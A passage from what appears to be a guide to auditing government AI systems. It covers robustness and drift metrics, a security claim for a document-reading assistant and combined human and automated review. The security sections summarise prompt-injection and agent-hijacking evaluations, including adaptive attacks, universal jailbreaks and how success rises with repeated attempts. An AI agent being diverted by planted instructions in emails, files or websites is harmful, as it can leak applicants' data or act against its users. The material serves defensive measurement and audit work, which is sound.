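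Linkage is usually more accurate than guessing from surnames, but it also produces errors. People without a fixed address and recent arrivals are harder to match, and they may be the applicants whom a model handles worst. The office's categories may also not fit the question. A register that records where someone's parents were born will classify the grandchild of migrants as being of native origin, even if officials treat that person as a foreigner. Offices also tend to suppress small counts to protect privacy, which removes the figures for small groups that an auditor most needs. To limit these losses, the agency can ask for separate match rates for flagged and unflagged applicants, and combine several years of data before sending the file.

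Lighthouse used a simpler arrangement in Amsterdam. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, the city ran them, and Lighthouse received the counts for eight demographic groupings. The journalists had to trust the city, which could in principle have returned false numbers. They saw no sign that it did, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, including how it had split the data for training and testing. A statistics office has less stake in the result than the agency whose model is being audited, and it can keep the linked file so that a second auditor can repeat the test.

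## Measuring robustness and security

The benefits agency could test its systems thoroughly on last year's applications and still have problems this year. Applicants may start photographing their payslips instead of scanning them, a recession may change who applies, or somebody may try to trick the software into revealing another person's file. A *robust* system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, and a *secure* one withstands deliberate misuse.

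An auditor can measure robustness or security only under stated conditions, because someone could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model. VentureBeat reported on tests in which attackers tried to make the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 follow malicious instructions. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

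### A robustness claim

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, apply the idea of an audit claim to robustness. For the software that reads payslips, the agency might write:

"When applicants photograph their payslips with a phone, version 1.4 of the payslip reader enters the right monthly income at least 90% of the time, and its accuracy is no more than 5 percentage points lower than on scans of the same payslips."

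The *system* here includes the software that crops and straightens the photograph, since a fault there can produce a wrong income just as a fault in the model can. The *required behaviour* is entering the right income. The *change in conditions* is the switch from scanner to phone. The *criterion* sets both a minimum accuracy and a limit on how far accuracy may fall, because neither is enough alone. A system that got 70% right with both scanner and phone would show no drop but be too inaccurate to use. One that fell from 99% to 91% would stay above the minimum but make nine times as many errors.

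Passing this test would not show that the reader can handle a payslip in a new layout. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not apply to others. The agency therefore needs a separate claim for each change it expects.

### Altered inputs and reworded questions

The simplest robustness test gives the system the same cases twice, once as they are and once altered. Suppose the agency scans and photographs 400 payslips. The reader gets 388 scans right (97%) and 376 photographs (94%). It reads 13 payslips correctly only from the scan, and one only from the photograph. The loss and its 95% confidence interval are:

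loss = (13 − 1) ÷ 400 = 3 percentage points

interval = 3 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(13 + 1 − (13 − 1)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 3 ± 1.8 points

The loss could therefore be as high as 4.8 points, just within the limit. With 400 scans and 400 photographs of *different* payslips, the same percentages would have given an interval of 0.1 to 5.9 points, and the agency could not have shown that it met its criterion. Using the same payslips twice gives a narrower interval because it removes differences between payslips from the comparison.

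The auditor should ask who took the photographs, because staff with new phones in a bright office will take better pictures than applicants do at home. The record should also state how the agency counts photographs that the reader rejects as illegible. If the reader rejects 60 of 400 photographs and misreads 10 of the rest, it is 97% accurate on the photographs it accepts but enters the right income for only 82.5% of applicants.

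For a language model that answers the public, the equivalent test is to reword the question. Suppose testers write 100 questions in five wordings each, and the system answers 90 of them correctly in each wording. If it fails on the same ten questions every time, people get the right answer to the other 90 however they ask. If it fails on a different ten in each wording, only 50 questions get a right answer every time. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the agency should also report the share of questions that the system answers correctly in all five wordings.

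Auditors should check accuracy as well as consistency, since a system can give the same wrong answer five times. Language models may also answer the same question differently at different times, so testers should repeat some questions word for word to see how much of the variation comes from the rewording. Somebody who knows the benefit rules has to check that each version still has the same right answer, because changing "partner" to "flatmate" could change what a person is entitled to. When calculating a confidence interval, the auditor should use a sample size of 100 questions rather than 500 answers, because the five answers to each question are not independent.

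### Later data and local data

Developers often test a model on a random share of the cases they collected for training. Those cases come from the same months and offices as the training data, so the test cannot show how well the model works on cases from later months or other offices. A better test is to train the model on applications from one year and measure its precision and recall on applications from the next. The agency should report that result as its forecast for live use, even if the random test gives higher scores.

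A model built on data from one place can also be used in another, as a Dutch risk tool built on Swedish data was. It then needs to be tested on local cases. Even within one agency, a good national average can hide an office where the model does badly, perhaps because many applicants there do seasonal work.

Auditors should be careful about singling out the office with the lowest measured precision, though. If 20 offices each have 100 flagged applications and the model's true precision is 30% everywhere, chance alone will typically leave the lowest office at about 21%. That office would fail a 25% criterion even though the model works as well there as in the other offices. Auditors can usually tell whether a low result is due to chance by taking a second sample from the same office.

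### Measuring drift

*Drift* is change after deployment in the data, the system or its surroundings that makes earlier test results less representative. Investigations take 90 days to show whether the fraud model has become less precise, but the agency can see at once whether different people are applying. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares the share of cases expected in each category (e) with the actual share (a):

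PSI = Σ(a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose the model's developers tested it on applicants of whom 50% were employed, 30% unemployed and 20% self-employed. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Applicants | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Unemployed | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

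The result would be zero if the shares were identical. The table also shows that the growth in self-employed applicants accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so the agency knows where to look.

It is harder to decide whether a PSI of 0.063 is large. Under a rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. An agency with a PSI of 0.22 could therefore choose the rule that suits it, unless it had named one beforehand.

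Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these limits have no statistical basis, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of cases and categories. Building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba multiplies the index by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. If the population has not changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution, so with three categories it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

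With 20,000 applications in each sample, the multiplier is 10,000 and the result is 629, so the change is certainly real. With 100 in each, as in a small office, the result is 3.1, which could easily be chance. Both cases get the same rating under the rule of thumb. The rule also gives false alarms in small samples with many categories. If that office sorted its 100 applicants into ten equal groups, the index would exceed 0.1 in more than 80% of months even if the population were stable.

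Statistical significance is also inadequate as the only rule. With 20,000 applications in each sample, even a shift of one percentage point from employed to self-employed is significant. The metric record should require a significant result and a minimum size of shift that the agency can justify. An agency that monitors 50 inputs will also get false alarms every month if it tests each at the 5% significance level. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

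Small categories can also have a large effect on the index. If a group grows from 0.1% to 2% of applicants, it adds 0.057 to the index, nearly as much as the ten-point shift in the table. If a category is empty in one of the samples, the index becomes infinite. Ba therefore prefers the related Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small. This measure cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), but *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that it is less sensitive to real shifts.

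The reference should always be the data on which the agency tested the model. An agency that compares each month with the one before could miss a slow change entirely. At one percentage point a month, the shift in the table would take ten months and never produce a monthly index above 0.001.

None of these indices measures errors. The model may handle self-employed applicants well, so the shift behind a PSI of 0.063 may do no harm. The index can also barely move while the model gets worse, for example if the mix of applicants stays the same but people learn which answers lower their scores. A drift alarm is a good reason to investigate an extra random sample, but the agency should keep sampling when there is no alarm. *Statement 38* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor both "performance and AI drift as per pre-defined metrics", and lets them choose the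 metrics.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

All the tests so far use samples. For some models, developers can instead prove mathematically that the output will stay the same for every input within a defined region. Such a proof is called a *robustness certificate*.

Suppose a simple fraud model adds up three answers, each scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and flags any application that scores 0.60 or more. If each answer can change by up to 0.05, the score can change by at most:

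0.05 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.05

Suppose the allowed changes to an application can raise its score by at most 0.05. An application that scores 0.50 can then reach no more than 0.55. No combination of those changes can get it flagged, so it gets a certificate. An application that scores 0.57 could reach 0.62 and be flagged, so it doesn't get one. The developer can then report the share of test applications with a certificate. For neural networks the calculation is much harder and usually overestimates how far the score could move, so an application without a certificate may still be stable. Some methods also give the guarantee only with a stated probability.

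Within its region, a certificate is stronger than any sample of inputs because it covers every possible input there, including those an attacker might pick. It guarantees that the output is stable, but the output can still be wrong. If the model wrongly flags an honest applicant, a certificate means the model would still flag that applicant after small changes to the form.

A certificate covers only small changes to particular applications, so it also provides no evidence about how the model would perform on a changed population. If twice as many self-employed people apply next year, their applications may lie far outside the certified regions, and the model could make many more mistakes while every existing certificate remained valid. The certificates would also remain valid if the government changed the definition of an overpayment, because the model's outputs would stay the same even though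 some of the correct answers had changed.

### A security claim

Suppose the agency introduces a language-model assistant that reads the documents applicants upload and drafts a summary for the caseworker. It can look things up in the agency's files. A security claim for it might read:

"An outsider who can upload documents, knows the assistant only from its public description, and makes up to 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of obtaining another applicant's bank details."

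The *asset* is the bank details. A different asset, such as the power to approve a payment, needs its own claim. The *attacker's knowledge* is assumed to exclude the assistant's code and internal instructions, so the claim no longer applies if those leak, and it doesn't cover a dishonest employee. The *tolerated success rate* applies to a given *number of attempts*, because a persistent attacker succeeds more often. That rate also depends on how many attackers the agency expects, because the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attackers, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests.

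Security metrics are of two kinds. Some measure the *controls* that the agency has in place, and others measure the *outcome* when somebody attacks.

| Metric | Kind | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Control | AI systems with a current authorization to operate ÷ all AI systems in use | Whether the security assessment examined the AI model |
| Logging | Control | Test actions that appear in the log ÷ all test actions | Whether anyone reads the log |
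| Patch time | Control | Days from the release of a security fix to its installation | Weaknesses that have no fix yet |
| Attack success | Outcome | Attack goals reached within the permitted attempts ÷ goals tried | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| Data leakage | Outcome | Test sessions that reveal a planted, fictitious record ÷ all test sessions | Leaks by routes outside the test |

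An *authorization to operate* is a senior official's formal approval to run a US government information system, given after a security assessment. Such controls are relatively easy to audit because auditors can count them and a missing one is a clear finding. Auditors found authorizations missing at the US Department of Agriculture, for example. But an assistant that is authorized, well logged and fully patched could still disclose bank details to someone who asks in the right way.

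Control metrics can also mislead when they leave out some cases. If the agency installed nine fixes in ten days each and has left another waiting for 200 days, the average for completed fixes is still ten days, so the record should count open fixes too. Agencies can also measure access controls. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the US and Australian cyber security agencies recommend giving each AI agent a distinct identity and the least access it needs. An auditor could list every type of record the assistant can open and ask which ones it opened in the past three months.

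Outcome metrics depend on controls such as logging. An agency that keeps poor logs will record few leaks, so "no known data breaches" is weak evidence of security until the auditor has tested the logging.

Australia's testing rules are stricter about faults than about attackers. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, agencies must test the system under heavy load, feed it incorrect or harmful inputs, deliberately introduce faults, and run it for long periods in extreme conditions. They "should" carry out adversarial testing, in which a *red team* tries to break the system's security and privacy protections. An agency could therefore meet every required criterion without using a red team. The Digital Transformation Agency's June 2026 *Agentic AI addendum* goes a little further by requiring agencies to test AI agents against unexpected inputs and listing adversarial situations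 among the methods they can use. It also says robustness testing should provide "simple and easy to measure metrics", but the simplest metric, the success rate of a single attempt, can be the most misleading.

### Why the number of attempts belongs in the metric

Suppose each attack on the assistant has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or 37%, so:

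chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 63%

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below 0.051%, or about one in 1,950. The test has to use the same number of attempts as the claim. As with the 59 payslips, 59 random attacks that all fail at the first attempt support only a limit of 5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. To support the agency's claim, the testers need 59 series of 100 attempts with no successes.

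Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, with the same initial success rate, 38% would have worked within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

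The measured rate rises more slowly because some attacks are much harder than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed on one goal in 100 and never on the rest. The success rate is then 1% whether the attacker makes one attempt at each goal or 100. If attackers learn nothing from their failures, an average success rate of 1% per attempt can rise to at most 63% over 100 attempts, though attackers who do learn could exceed that.

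*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences in difficulty to predict the results of long attacks from shorter ones. Using 100 attempts per goal, its method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also reports that one method of attack worked less often than another at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same could happen with defences, so an agency that compares two products on single attempts might buy the one that is less secure against a persistent attacker. The predictions apply only to the set of goals and the system tested, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurements if either changed.

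Published success rates are often hard to compare for this reason. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one method of attack and 31% for another. The first figure came from picking the best of 392 responses for each goal, the second from a single response. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. The researchers also reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study. Of the ten in the political activities category, they judged that only one would clearly break the rules of OpenAI, one of the model providers, if the model complied. An agency should define its own attack goals and make sure achieving each one would do real damage.

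Whoever judges the attacks can also distort the result. Testers often use a second AI model to decide whether an attack worked. If it recognises 90% of real successes but also mistakes 2% of failures for successes, a true rate of 1% becomes:

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%

Most of the reported successes would be false. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two equally secure systems can get different scores if the judge makes different errors on each, even if it is equally accurate on both. The agency should therefore publish the judge's error rates for the system under test.

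### Testing against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time, because developers train their models to resist it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect in early 2025 by testing *agent hijacking*, in which malicious text in an email, file or website diverts an AI agent from its task. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

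The model is long out of date, but the method still applies. An auditor who relied on the published attacks would have concluded that the model resisted about nine in ten attacks. Testing on held-back tasks showed that the new attacks had not simply been fitted to a few examples.

CAISI then looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files, and their success rates differed widely. An average across such different harms does little to help the official who has to accept the risk. The benefits agency should report one rate for bank details and another for payments.

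A year later, CAISI analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model, although the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An auditor with little money could therefore start with attacks that have worked on a stronger model. If those fail, the auditor still needs to try some designed for the system being audited.

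Another outcome metric is the effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The institute's experts found them in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. A success rate alone would not show that improvement, because the experts succeeded against both models. The agency could state its own claim in hours of expert work, though the result would depend on the experts' skill.

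Attacks succeed much less often against more recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a broader test by Gray Swan. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would only show that the true success rate was probably below 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Writing about another test, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that 6,000 failed attempts give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against using these models where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

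Agencies cannot always get such figures from vendors. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no results for this kind of attack on its Gemini 3 models. If the vendor's figures do not match the agency's claim, the agency has to run its own test or make a weaker claim. It also has to repeat the test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends testing in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application.

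### Forty-four requirements for a robustness audit

In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and every requirement had at least 72% agreement. Two respondents pointed out that the list omitted components from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

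That last requirement is important for public agencies because they often buy their models. The auditor should identify every outside model, dataset and service the system depends on, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and state how limited access weakens the audit's conclusion. Other requirements are to list the conditions the audit excludes and to reassess the system when its model, data or surroundings change. Some respondents warned against repeating the full assessment after each minor update, so the agency should decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new test.

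The ratings are weak evidence that the list is right. Few people would disagree that an audit should check the quality of its data. Only 42 of the 128 respondents had worked on auditing or assessing the robustness of AI, and about 40% had less than a year's experience of it. The search also required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed technical research. Deloitte, which helped fund the study, had no role in its design or analysis.

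Above all, nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest asking several auditors to assess the same system, with and without the list, to see whether the list makes their conclusions more consistent. Until then, an auditor can use the list to check a plan for gaps, but should not treat meeting all 44 requirements as proof that a system is robust.

### Trade-offs with accuracy, fairness and cost

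One of the 44 requirements is to check whether a gain in robustness has made something else worse. Suppose the developers retrain the payslip reader on blurred photographs. Its accuracy rises from 94% to 96% on photographs but falls from 97% to 96% on scans. If 30% of applicants send photographs, overall accuracy drops slightly, from 96.1% to 96.0%. The change raises overall accuracy only if more than a third of applicants send photographs. The agency therefore needs to know the current mix of photographs and scans before it decides, and to check again as the mix changes.

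Robustness safeguards can also affect groups differently. If the reader sends unclear photographs to a caseworker, it makes fewer errors, but people with old phones or no access to a scanner wait longer. A security filter that stops 90% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of honest applications would delay about 200 of 20,000 honest applicants a month, perhaps mostly those who write in another language. The agency should compare the rate of wrongful blocks between groups, just as it compares wrongful fraud flags.

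Testing also costs money, because somebody has to design the attempts and check the results. The agency's security claim needs 5,900 attempts. If the budget covers only 59 series of ten attempts, the agency can claim less than a 5% chance of a successful attack over ten attempts, but not over 100.

An agency could limit each account to ten uploads. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, this would reduce an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% with 100 uploads to about 10%. An attacker who opened ten accounts would again have a 63% chance, and an honest applicant with a poor phone camera might use up all ten uploads on one payslip.

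## Combining automated checks with human review

The benefits agency uses the term "human review" both when a caseworker corrects a wrong income in a summary drafted by its language-model assistant and when an auditor compares 400 old summaries with the documents. These are different kinds of review, because the caseworker is part of the system that the auditor is examining.

The caseworker tries to stop an error before it affects an applicant, while the auditor tries to find out how often the assistant makes errors, how many of them caseworkers stop, and whether the agency's automated tests can be trusted. The auditor can't learn this from a count of corrections alone, because even a diligent office could correct hundreds of summaries a month without knowing how many errors it had missed.

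The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) relied on the first kind of review and had little of the second. Its clinicians use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for tasks such as drafting notes and summarising patients' care. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. Nobody centrally evaluated the output. Medical records did not label text the tools had written, so VA could not readily find it later, look for patterns of error or investigate a safety incident.

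A clinician may well catch a wrong dose in a draft note, but cannot see whether the same prompt has produced the same error in other clinics. VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised note-taking tool, as high-impact, which triggered testing before deployment and human oversight. It had not classified the chat tools this way, although staff used them for similar notes. VA OIG recommended that the department evaluate the chat tools as high-impact and include AI risks in its patient safety programmes, and the Under Secretary for Health agreed.

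### Running a combined audit

Suppose the benefits agency's assistant drafts 10,000 summaries in three months. An audit that combines automated checks with human review could go like this:

1. The auditor defines an error before seeing any results. A summary is wrong if it gives an amount, date or name that differs from the documents, or leaves out a source of income or a bank account.
2. An automated checker compares all 10,000 summaries with the documents. It marks 600 of them, or 6%, as wrong.
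3. The auditor draws 400 of the 10,000 summaries at random, whether or not the checker marked them. Reviewers judge each one against the documents without seeing the checker's answer.
4. Reviewers also read the 600 marked summaries and any that caseworkers or applicants dispute.
5. A written rule settles disagreements between the checker and the reviewers.
6. Developers use what the reviewers found to correct the checker, and the next audit draws a new random sample.

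The checker can cover every case, but it finds only the kinds of error it can recognise. It would probably notice a misread figure but might miss an omitted bank account. People can notice both, but the agency cannot afford to have them read everything. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, has used AI since 2021 for quality assurance when it anonymises judgments. The Swiss Federal Audit Office has examined this use. Software can scan every judgment for names, but somebody has to read a random selection of judgments in full to learn how many names the software misses.

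The rule for disagreements could require a second reviewer, who knows neither answer, to judge the summary again. If the two reviewers differ, a benefits specialist would decide and record the reason. No case could be dropped from the sample because it was too hard to settle. Without a record of these decisions, an auditor would face the same difficulty as in Barcelona, where nobody logged how the analysts used their search filters.

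Having a second reviewer examine only the cases where the checker and the first reviewer disagreed would bias the result towards the checker. The second reviewer can overturn decisions that contradicted the checker, but never sees the cases where the checker and the first reviewer made the same mistake. The auditor should therefore also send the second reviewer some randomly chosen cases where the two agreed, mixed in with the disagreements.

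### Joining the two sets of results

In the random sample of 400, the reviewers find 34 wrong summaries and the checker marks 24:

| | Reviewer: wrong | Reviewer: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: wrong | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Checker: right | 14 | 362 | 376 |
| Total | 34 | 366 | 400 |

The checker missed 14 errors and raised 4 false alarms, so it marked 10 summaries too few. The auditor can use this to correct its result for all 10,000:

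error rate = automated rate over all cases + average of (human − automated) in the sample

error rate = 600 ÷ 10,000 + (34 − 24) ÷ 400 = 6.0% + 2.5% = 8.5%

Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimator*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to machine-learning predictions in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The checker's 6.0% has no sampling error as a description of these 10,000 summaries, because the checker read them all. The uncertainty comes from the correction. The difference between human and checker is +1 for each of the 14 missed errors, −1 for each of the 4 false alarms, and 0 for the other 382 cases. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

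8.5% ± 1.96 × √(((14 + 4) ÷ 400 − (10 ÷ 400)²) ÷ 400) = 8.5% ± 2.1 percentage points

The human sample alone also gives 8.5% (34 of 400), but with an interval of ±2.7 points. Without the checker, people would have to review about 700 summaries to narrow the interval to ±2.1 points.

The two estimates match only because the checker happened to mark 6% of the sample, the same rate as for all the summaries. Suppose the sample had, by chance, contained 30 summaries that the checker marked and 40 that the reviewers found wrong. The human sample alone would give 10%. The combined estimate would still be 6.0% + 2.5% = 8.5%, because it corrects for the excess of marked summaries in the sample.

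A poor checker makes the combined estimate less precise than the estimate from human review alone. If the checker had missed 20 errors and raised 20 false alarms, the interval would be ±3.1 points. The auditor can reduce this risk by multiplying the checker's results by a weight between 0 and 1 wherever they appear in the formula. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.8, which narrows the interval only from ±2.1 to ±2.0 points.

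The method depends on the sample being random. If the auditor had instead taken 400 summaries that caseworkers disputed, the checker might have missed 60 errors and raised 4 false alarms. The correction would then be 14 points and the estimate 20%, which would mostly reflect what caseworkers dispute. The checker must also stay the same throughout, so developers must not use the 400 reviewed cases to adjust it until the auditor has calculated the correction.

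Suppose reviewers read all 600 marked summaries and confirm 500 errors. They also found 14 errors among the 376 sampled summaries that the checker had passed, which suggests about 350 errors among all 9,400 it passed. The estimated total is 850, again 8.5%, with an interval of ±1.8 points. The 576 additional reviews add little precision for the work they take, but they let the agency correct 500 summaries.

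### When reviewers are wrong

So far, the calculation treats the reviewers' answers as the truth. Suppose they recognise only 80% of wrong summaries and mistakenly reject 1% of correct ones. The auditor can then work back from the measured rate:

true error rate = (8.5% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 9.5%

The interval also widens to about ±2.7 points, even if the auditor knows the 80% and the 1% exactly. Reviewing more summaries would not remove the bias, because the reviewers would keep making the same mistakes. The auditor can estimate how often they are wrong by having specialists re-examine a random part of the sample without time pressure.

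Reviewers distort the estimate more if they see the checker's answers first. Suppose this led them to overlook half of the 14 errors that the checker missed. The correction would fall to (7 − 4) ÷ 400 = 0.75 points and the estimate to about 6.8%. The interval would also narrow to ±1.6 points, making the less accurate estimate look more precise.

A simpler test of the reviewers is to give the same cases to two of them separately. Suppose that, out of 400 summaries, the first reviewer marks 34 as wrong and the second marks 30, including 24 that both mark as wrong. Both mark another 360 as right, so they agree on 384 summaries, or 96%. That figure is less impressive than it seems, because a second reviewer who never found an error would still have agreed with the first on 91.5%.

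*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement to expect by chance. Reviewers who picked 8.5% and 7.5% of the summaries at random would agree 85.3% of the time, so:

kappa = (96.0% − 85.3%) ÷ (100% − 85.3%) = 0.73

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a reviewer who never finds an error scores 0. A widely used scale calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa also tends to fall when errors become rarer, even if the reviewers are just as careful, so comparing kappa values between programmes is risky.

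Kappa also does not show whether one rater finds more errors than the other. The checker and the first reviewer have a kappa of 0.67, not far below the 0.73 for two people. Yet 14 of their 18 disagreements are errors that the checker missed, so the checker understates the error rate. An auditor should report the four counts along with kappa. Two people trained from the same mistaken handbook will agree on the wrong answer, so even perfect agreement would not prove that the reviewers are right.

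### Do officials catch the system's errors?

The auditor now estimates that 850 of the 10,000 summaries were wrong. The agency may argue that a caseworker reads every summary before making a decision, but how well this protects applicants depends on how many errors caseworkers catch.

Some of the clearest evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

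Public officials do not always defer in this way. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants). They may still have followed bad advice from either source.

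Participants in the second experiment also showed *selective adherence*, following advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not, possibly because they were tested soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made discrimination by algorithm front-page news. An agency that ran such a test right after a scandal could therefore get a better result than it would a few years later.

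People can also override a tool selectively. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on a defendant's risk score. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. As in Barcelona's hiring pipeline, an auditor who tested only the software would have missed this disparity.

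In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online participants estimated whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. The participants were not judges, so the results may not apply to courtrooms, but they cast doubt on the value of asking staff whether they feel able to spot the tool's mistakes.

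In a more encouraging case, a technical fault caused the screening tool at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show some staff the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which may have helped. But access to other information cannot fully explain who catches errors, because the radiologists had the image in front of them and many still accepted the wrong rating.

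In these studies, the share of errors that human reviewers catch depends on the task, the staff and what they know besides the machine's answer. The studies therefore provide no general catch rate, and an agency has to measure its own.

### Testing oversight instead of assuming it

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe it and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies expect. The requirement then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it to the caseworker who missed an error.

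The usual reply is that agencies should improve weak oversight rather than remove the last person who might notice a mistake. Both sides can accept that oversight should count as a safeguard only if the agency has evidence that it works. Green proposes that agencies should have to present this evidence before they use an algorithm, and that the public should be able to review it.

An agency can collect that evidence with *seeded errors*, mistakes it plants to see whether staff notice. Airport security services do this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of bags. The benefits agency could alter 60 of the 10,000 summaries, for instance by changing an income or leaving out a bank account, and restore the correct versions before anyone decides the claims. If caseworkers notice 42 of the 60, the catch rate is 70%, with an interval of about 58% to 82%.

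The auditor can combine this with the estimate from the random sample:

errors that reach a decision = 850 × (1 − 0.70) = 255

The agency can now state that it expects between about 150 and 360 uncorrected errors with human oversight in place, allowing only for the uncertainty in the catch rate. The auditor should also count how often caseworkers change correct summaries, because a caseworker who distrusts everything the assistant writes could catch every seeded error and still introduce new errors.

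Planting too many errors would distort the test, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A training exercise in which half the summaries are wrong would therefore make caseworkers seem more vigilant than they are. The 60 planted errors would avoid this problem because they would barely change the share of wrong summaries that caseworkers see.

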